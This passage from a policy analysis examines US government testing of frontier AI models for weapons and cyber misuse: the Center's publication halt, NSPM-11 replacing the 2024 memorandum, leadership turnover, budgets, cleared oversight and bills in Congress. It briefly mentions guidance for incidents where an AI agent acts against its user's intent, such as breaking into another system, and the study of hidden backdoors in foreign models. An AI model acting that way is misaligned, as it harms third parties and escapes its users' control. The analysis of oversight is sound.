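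Two members of Congress objected, including Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, who wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. Budd praised the NSA's expertise and supported the effort to protect critical infrastructure, but asked them to let the Center publish its research "to the extent possible". He argues in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) that open findings help other researchers, and that the Center's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. The letter lists the NSA's director and the Treasury Secretary among those copied.

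Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked for the "specific justifications" for blocking the Center's reports, for removing documents about its agreements with companies, and for the turnover of its directors. He was particularly annoyed that the Center had dropped propaganda and censorship from its latest reviews of Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told the Center to study both. He wanted answers by 1 September.

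No reply to either letter has become public. The White House told the Journal only that "numerous agencies" contribute to the president's AI agenda, and in November it did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the Center. Both letters are mainly about Chinese models and the benefits of open research. Neither includes a question about whether American developers receive or use the government's findings, so even a full reply would leave the effect on misuse assessments unclear.

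### False reassurance and help for attackers

Publishing too little and publishing too much can both do harm. A company can write "tested with government partners" after a good test, a bad test or a test whose results it ignored. People who can't see the results may trust the model equally in each case, assuming that an agency with secret knowledge would have spoken up if there were a problem. A bank might then give the model access to its internal systems, or a legislator might decide that a stricter law is unnecessary.

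The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety testing, in which the government crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. Nobody can use a crash report to make other people's cars less safe, but an attacker could learn from a detailed report on a model's help with weapons which model to use, which questions it answers well, and which step the government considers hard. Even a brief statement can reveal something. For example, if a company publishes its thresholds and then announces that it changed one on NNSA's advice, anyone can find out which by comparing the two versions.

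On the public evidence, false reassurance looks like a bigger danger at present than helping attackers, because companies' current statements reveal far too little to help anybody build anything. A reader of the GPT-6 Astra card can't tell whether the US government contributed to the model's misuse assessment at all. Companies could publish the basic facts of each test, and whether it changed anything, without coming close to revealing a secret. If reporting a change would reveal the reason for it, they could wait until the next model or report several changes together. A statement such as "Government advice led to two changes in our weapons assessments this year" would give an attacker very little information, but somebody with a clearance could still check it.

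Britain has shown that a government can publish more than the United States does. Besides Zero Energy, the British institute has released results for Claude Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises the results. These reports don't appear to have caused an attack, though that would be hard to trace. Criminals already know that the best models are good at hacking. The British example is less reassuring for biology, where publishing a bottleneck could save someone years of work.

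### Who could check in secret

Some facts will stay secret, so someone with a clearance would have to read them on the public's behalf. That person should be independent of both the company and the agency that advised it, and should know enough about weapons or computer attacks to judge the advice. Few people meet all these conditions.

Members of Congress can receive classified information without a clearance, though their staff need one. The intelligence committees oversee the NSA, the armed services committees oversee NNSA, and other committees oversee NIST, so no single committee sees all the work. A committee can hold a closed hearing and demand documents from a company as well as an agency. An individual member mostly can't, which is one reason Budd and Khanna could be ignored. Congress mainly lacks expertise, so a committee could establish that NNSA's advice reached Anthropic and that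 Anthropic changed something, but would struggle to tell whether the change was right. It could ask for help from the Government Accountability Office, which has cleared auditors and often publishes unclassified versions of its classified reports.

Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal departments, are better suited to routine checks. In 2014, the Homeland Security inspector general published a review of Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, a program for sharing classified signs of cyberattacks. The Energy Department's inspector general could similarly count how many of NNSA's warnings reached a developer, how long they took, and how many led to a change. But inspectors general audit their own departments, so they see only part of the company's side. The president can also dismiss them, as Trump did with about 17 in January 2025.

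Outside laboratories have the best technical knowledge. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed several defence research centres as outside assessors for the cyber threshold, and a similar arrangement could work for weapons. Los Alamos and Livermore already review each other's assessments of American warheads, so one could check the advice the other gave a developer. But both work for NNSA and might share its biases, such as thinking too much about states and too little about amateurs.

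A cleared assessor could also work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that on-site evaluation is common in industries such as nuclear power, while most outside evaluators of AI have had no access to developers' live internal systems. Someone with that access could see whether a new threshold is in force or exists only in a document. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) is more sceptical, warning that companies already control the terms of outside evaluation and sometimes allow very little time for it, and that assessors "embedded" in a company may come to serve its purposes. Giving assessors a fixed term and a salary from outside the company would reduce this risk.

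The new Illinois law will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law, including their own published frameworks. But an auditor without a clearance could confirm that a company followed its threshold for biological weapons without knowing that classified information shows the threshold is set at the wrong level. In Britain, there is a gap earlier in the process. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses to give the British institute a model before release.

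The reader who checks the assessment needs permission to publish a conclusion. The agency will reasonably want to review the wording for secrets, but it could also use the review to remove criticism. A developer and its government partner could agree before the test on a few standard sentences, including "the reader could not confirm that the advice changed the assessment", and let the reader choose among them without further approval.

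## Keeping the arrangements running through changes in US policy

A developer that signed an agreement with the Center in August 2024 has since worked with it under two US presidents and three names. In 2026 alone, at least three people have led the Center. Most of the testing continued through these changes. The table shows where each arrangement stood in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | State in early December 2026 | Did it survive? |
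|---|---|---|
| The Center's agreements with developers | Renegotiated, with three more companies added in May 2026 | Yes |
| Classified cyber tests by the NSA | An order of June 2026 added a benchmark and a threshold | Yes, and they grew |
| Early access for British testers | The White House asked for a delay in September and reversed this in October | Yes |
| TRAINS Taskforce | More than 10 agencies in May 2026, no public sign of activity since | Probably |
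| NNSA's work with Anthropic | Under review since early 2026, with no public decision | Unknown |
| Classified tests for chemical and biological weapons | Planned in 2024, with no public results | Unknown |
| Published test results | Mostly stopped in June 2026 | No |

The surviving arrangements are less certain to continue than they were in 2024, because the presidential memorandum that ordered much of this testing is no longer in force.

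### The 2024 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which President Biden signed on 24 October, divided the testing of AI models among agencies according to what each knew. The Center would lead unclassified tests before release, covering computer attacks and chemical and biological weapons. The Energy Department, mostly through NNSA, would lead on nuclear weapons. The NSA would build classified tests of how much a model could speed up computer attacks. Energy, Homeland Security and the Center would plan classified tests for chemical and biological weapons, with precautions so that nobody mistook them for weapons development.

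The nuclear instructions were the most detailed. Biden told the Energy Department to set up systems that could use Restricted Data and secret information about threats, and to work out how to move a company's model into them quickly and legally. The department had to finish its first evaluation of a leading model within 30 days of receiving it. By comparison, NNSA's pilot with Anthropic was due to last ten months. The department also had to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training that might make them more capable.

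Two other rules could have helped developers even more. Any agency that tested an AI model had to share the results with the Center within 30 days, subject to the usual secrecy rules. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm the public, the Center was the main channel for telling the developer and recommending fixes. A weapons laboratory therefore had a set way to get a warning to the developer, though the warning might arrive without its most useful details.

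Biden left office before any of the testing deadlines arrived. The 120-day deadline for the NSA and the Energy Department to build their new capabilities fell on 21 February 2025, a month into Trump's presidency. By the end of 2024, the Center had already tested at least two models before their release, as required. It is not public whether the other agencies met their deadlines.

On his first day back in office, Trump repealed Executive Order 14110, Biden's main order on AI (Congressional Research Service). Biden had issued the memorandum to carry out one section of that order, but as a separate directive, so the repeal did not cancel it. Shaw (2025) wrote that month in *The National Security Memo on AI* that the memorandum's remaining significance was unclear and that Trump could rescind it at any time. Three days after the repeal, Trump ordered officials to review everything agencies had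 done under Executive Order 14110 (US Code notes, reprinted by CustomsMobile). But he left the memorandum in force for more than sixteen months.

### What NSPM-11 replaced

Trump finally rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026, replacing them with a new directive, NSPM-11. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes Biden's memorandum as an outdated document that had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

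NSPM-11 legally replaced the 2024 memorandum but did not reassign most of the misuse testing. Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed three days earlier, covers only the cyber testing.

| Task in the 2024 memorandum | Who had it | In the public text of the two June 2026 directives |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified tests before release | The Center | Not mentioned |
| Classified cyber tests | NSA | Ordered again, with a threshold |
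| Classified nuclear and radiological tests | Energy, through NNSA | Not mentioned |
| Plan for classified chemical and biological tests | Energy, Homeland Security and the Center | Not mentioned |
| Sharing results with the Center within 30 days | Every agency that tests models | Not mentioned |
| Telling the developer about a danger | The Center | Cyber assessments only, "as appropriate" |

NSPM-11 orders some testing, but mainly to find out whether the AI that soldiers and spies use is reliable and controllable. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard methods for this. The White House did not address the new directive to the Commerce Secretary, whose department runs the Center and was among the recipients in 2024. The directive also has a classified annex, which could contain instructions on misuse testing.

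Agencies can continue testing under their own legal powers, which NSPM-11 leaves untouched. NNSA, for example, doesn't need a presidential memorandum to test whether models can help with bomb designs. But the 2024 memorandum required the Energy Department to give the president a yearly assessment of nuclear risks from AI, so its officials would have had to explain a year without any tests. Under the public rules, at least, the department can now simply reassign its weapons specialists to other work.

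### The Center from 2025 to late 2026

The Center's mission had also changed a year earlier, when the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), released on 3 June, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", which seemed to mean that the old institute's work would end.

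But the tasks Lutnick gave the Center were much the same as before. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations. Like Biden, he named computer attacks, biological threats and chemical weapons as the main risks. He dropped discrimination, civil rights and the risk of AI systems acting on their own. He added the study of foreign models, including any hidden backdoors, and told the Center to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The Center also had to work with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, so it still had a reason to convene TRAINS.

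By mid-2025, the new administration had adopted most of the testing programme as its own. Its AI Action Plan, published that July, recommended that the Center evaluate leading models for national security risks, together with agencies that know about cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats. NIST later renegotiated the Center's older agreements with developers to reflect both the plan and Lutnick's instructions.

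The leadership was much less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed the Center's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Burns was a highly respected former Anthropic researcher, and that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and worked at MITRE, resigned in July after three months.

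In *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, Bennet (2026) reports that, according to a Commerce Department official, everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was interim. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

During Fall's three months, the Commerce Department removed details of the new agreements from its website in May, and the halt to publication followed in June. Neither step seems to have ended the testing. Two sources told Transformer in July that the Center was still testing leading models and doing research, as it had under Biden. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety.

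The Center had little influence over what the government did with its results. Transformer reports that the Center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the company to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Officials briefed Fall on what the model could do, but White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders with access to the president largely made the decision among themselves.

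On 29 September, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By October, the Center was using its latest name, CAISSI, and the NSA's AI Security Center had become the Super Intelligence Security Center. CAISSI's publicly known tasks did not change with the name.

### Ten million dollars

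The Center's regular budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News. Transformer puts the Center's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. It says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends $80 million to $90 million on its institute, which also has more than three times the Center's staff.

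The difference probably affects what developers learn. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses discovered by the British institute and none by the Center. The Center may have found some that the companies didn't publish, but they have no obvious reason to consistently credit only the British. A larger team can spend weeks on one model's safeguards. The Center has completed about two evaluations a month, so even if it did nothing else, its regular budget would provide only roughly $400,000 for each.

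That figure leaves out what other agencies contribute. When a chemist from a national laboratory helps with a test, the Energy Department presumably still pays the chemist's salary. TRAINS is therefore a cheap way for the Center, a small office, to get expertise, but the Center depends on other agencies to keep lending their people.

### Whether TRAINS is still active

There is no public evidence of any TRAINS activity after May 2026. Early that month, NIST said the taskforce was still expanding and that testers regularly gave feedback through it.

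That was a month before Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum. NIST had introduced TRAINS in November 2024 to carry out that memorandum, so the taskforce has lost the presidential instruction it was created to fulfil. It could continue under Lutnick's 2025 instructions for the Center to work with most of the same departments. It could also have stopped meeting without an announcement.

The lack of recent news about the taskforce is only weak evidence that it has stopped, because for most of its existence an outsider would have found little more than the original announcement.

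Some indirect evidence suggests that the agencies still cooperate. On 20 October, the NSA (2026) announced that its security centre, the Center, CISA and others had issued guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing. The guidance gives ten practices for cases where an AI agent does something its user didn't intend, such as breaking into another computer system. All three named bodies belonged to TRAINS at the start, and the subject is close to the taskforce's work. But the announcement doesn't mention TRAINS, and the agencies could have written the guidance together without it.

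CISA's position is less certain than the guidance suggests. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found in November that the administration had left the agency out of public discussions of its new AI task force. Experts told him that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators. A developer that wants CISA's help with a threat model for power companies should therefore check that the agency is still involved.

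A developer should ask the Center whether TRAINS still meets and which agencies will see its model. It should also get the name of a specialist at the agency whose knowledge it needs. If the taskforce disappeared, a company that had worked only through the Center would have to start looking for that expertise again.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute over military uses of Claude could have ended Anthropic's shared testing with the government. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and NNSA's tests of Claude have been in doubt since.

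The dispute did not stop other agencies from working with Anthropic on cyber risks, where the government probably had the most to gain from seeing the company's latest models. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* reports that the NSA was using Mythos when Trump signed NSPM-11 in June. The Center tested Anthropic's models that month, and Anthropic later told both agencies about the weaknesses its models had found in cryptography.

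Under NSPM-11, an agency can make an exception to test a disfavoured company's model, but each exception can last no more than a year. The agency's head must personally report it in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. This requirement may deter an agency head who is willing to help test Anthropic's models but doesn't consider the test necessary.

The rule also covers subcontractors. Anthropic relied on Amazon to prepare Claude for government use, so an agency could lose its secure copy of the model even without a contract with Anthropic. A voluntary testing agreement may not count as a contract, in which case it would need no exception, but testers would still need somewhere to run the model.

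The clearest damage to the Center was probably the loss of Burns. If the White House removed him partly because he had worked at Anthropic, the Center will find it harder to recruit from leading developers. Few people outside those companies know how to get the most out of these models in a test.

### Why the testing lasted

Both administrations wanted to know whether AI could help people attack computer networks or make weapons. They disagreed about regulation, bias and censorship, but a test of whether a model can help someone culture a pathogen doesn't depend much on any of these. The arrival of Mythos in spring 2026 gave Trump's officials a more urgent reason to continue the programme, which they might otherwise have let lapse.

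Drawing on existing agency budgets also helped keep TRAINS running. The NSA, NNSA and the national laboratories have large budgets and permanent staff for studying weapons and computer attacks, so they can test a model without asking Congress for a new programme, and ending TRAINS would save almost nothing. But an agency can also withdraw its specialists without a public decision, because the taskforce has no budget line whose removal would be noticed.

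Companies had their own reasons to continue working with the Center, which gives them a single contact in the government and access to experts they may not be able to hire. ABC News reports that by August OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the Center more money and support. A company's agreement with the Center also didn't depend on Biden's order, so the two sides could keep it going by rewriting it to suit the new administration. Companies gained another reason to continue in June 2026, when officials showed that they could shut a model down.

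Publishing reports had fewer defenders because it mainly benefits customers, researchers and rival developers, who take no part in officials' decisions about whether to publish. Officials risk embarrassment if a report is wrong or criticises a company the president likes. Every report also needs somebody's approval, so one instruction was enough to stop most of them.

The director's job was vulnerable for a similar reason. The White House can replace a director in a day, but replacing the people who know how to run the tests would take years. ABC News reports that some of them have left the Center, and losing a few more could harm an office this size more than another change of director.

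### The move to the White House

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the Center. They would report to Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and National Cyber Director Cairncross. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the Center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

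The White House was already involved. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to help manage the Center. That would have been in April, the month the White House removed Burns. The invitation would explain why Cairncross was among the officials who told the Center in June to pause publication.

On 4 October, Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and includes the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence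 Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

Clayton coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so he is well placed to find out for a developer who is trying to build a weapon and where they are stuck. There is no public sign that he has done so. Trump described the group's purpose broadly, as keeping America ahead in AI and protecting Americans' interests.

In November, the Trump AI task force discussed how to get critical industries to report attacks that use AI (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). Such reports could improve threat models if they reached developers. But the law that protects companies from some lawsuits when they share signs of an attack was due to expire in December. If it lapses, company lawyers may want to review each report before anyone sends it.

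It is unclear how the Force and the Center relate to each other. The Center's senior officials were to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, but its acting director still works for Commerce. Meanwhile, Clayton coordinates AI policy across the government. A developer that receives conflicting advice from these people can't look up whose advice takes priority.

Critics of the move fear that the White House will politicise the Center's work, and that officials may change or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Recent events support the critics, as White House officials had already removed a director and halted most of the Center's publications. An informal reporting line also makes interference harder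 to trace, because there may be no document showing who can change a finding.

Supporters of the move think being closer to the president could give the Center more influence and perhaps more money. The suspension of Fable and Mythos supports their view, because those who decided on it apparently paid little attention to the Center's tests. A White House official told The Information that the reason for the move was coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

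Both sides could be right, because officials can listen to a tester more closely while also controlling what the tester publishes. So far, more evidence supports the critics. The Center had no permanent director in November and had not received a larger budget, which Congress would have to approve.

For developers, the Center's influence in the White House matters less than getting specialists' findings quickly and unchanged. If a laboratory finds that a company has misidentified its bottleneck, the correction may now have to go through two busy presidential advisers, though they could also speed it up by telling a reluctant agency to share. A developer can protect itself a little by asking for technical findings directly from the people who ran the test, with any policy advice to follow separately.

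### Bills in Congress

The Center has no law of its own setting out its duties. Lutnick changed its name and mission with a press statement, and a future secretary could close it almost as easily. Several proposals in Congress would change this.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in late June 2026, would write the Center's current work into law and raise its budget to $20 million. Transformer reports that some members wanted more, but a procedural rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by another committee. The Center's budget would still be only about a quarter of the British institute's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects the Center could then do its current work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". Legal protection might help more than the money, since good researchers may be reluctant to join an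 office that could disappear.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would go much further. It would authorise $100 million a year, move the Center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors of AI models. Leading developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. Most Democrats found a section limiting state AI laws too broad, which left the draft little chance of passing as a single bill. Obernolte and Trahan then tried to pass parts of it separately.

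Lawmakers have also discussed moving the Center to another department. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, so it may be uncomfortable with a finding that would delay a valuable product. Moving the Center to the Energy Department would put it closest to classified knowledge about weapons, because NNSA and the national laboratories are there. But the department also uses AI heavily and has agreements with AI companies, so it has conflicts of interest too. The AI Security and Innovation Act would only require a study of such a move.

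Other members of Congress want to make testing compulsory. In October Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent tests, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). The Congressional Research Service also lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluations of certain AI models before release, though it presumably concerns discrimination more than weapons. Stronger proposals followed in the autumn, including plans for a regulator that could block dangerous models. None of these measures had become law by early December.

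Writing the Center's present duties into law would not require the NSA or NNSA to tell it anything. Congress could fix this by also writing into law the 2024 memorandum's 30-day limit for sharing test results and its requirement that one named office warn the developer. Congress would also have to decide what happens when a result is too secret for either the Center's staff or the developer's to read.
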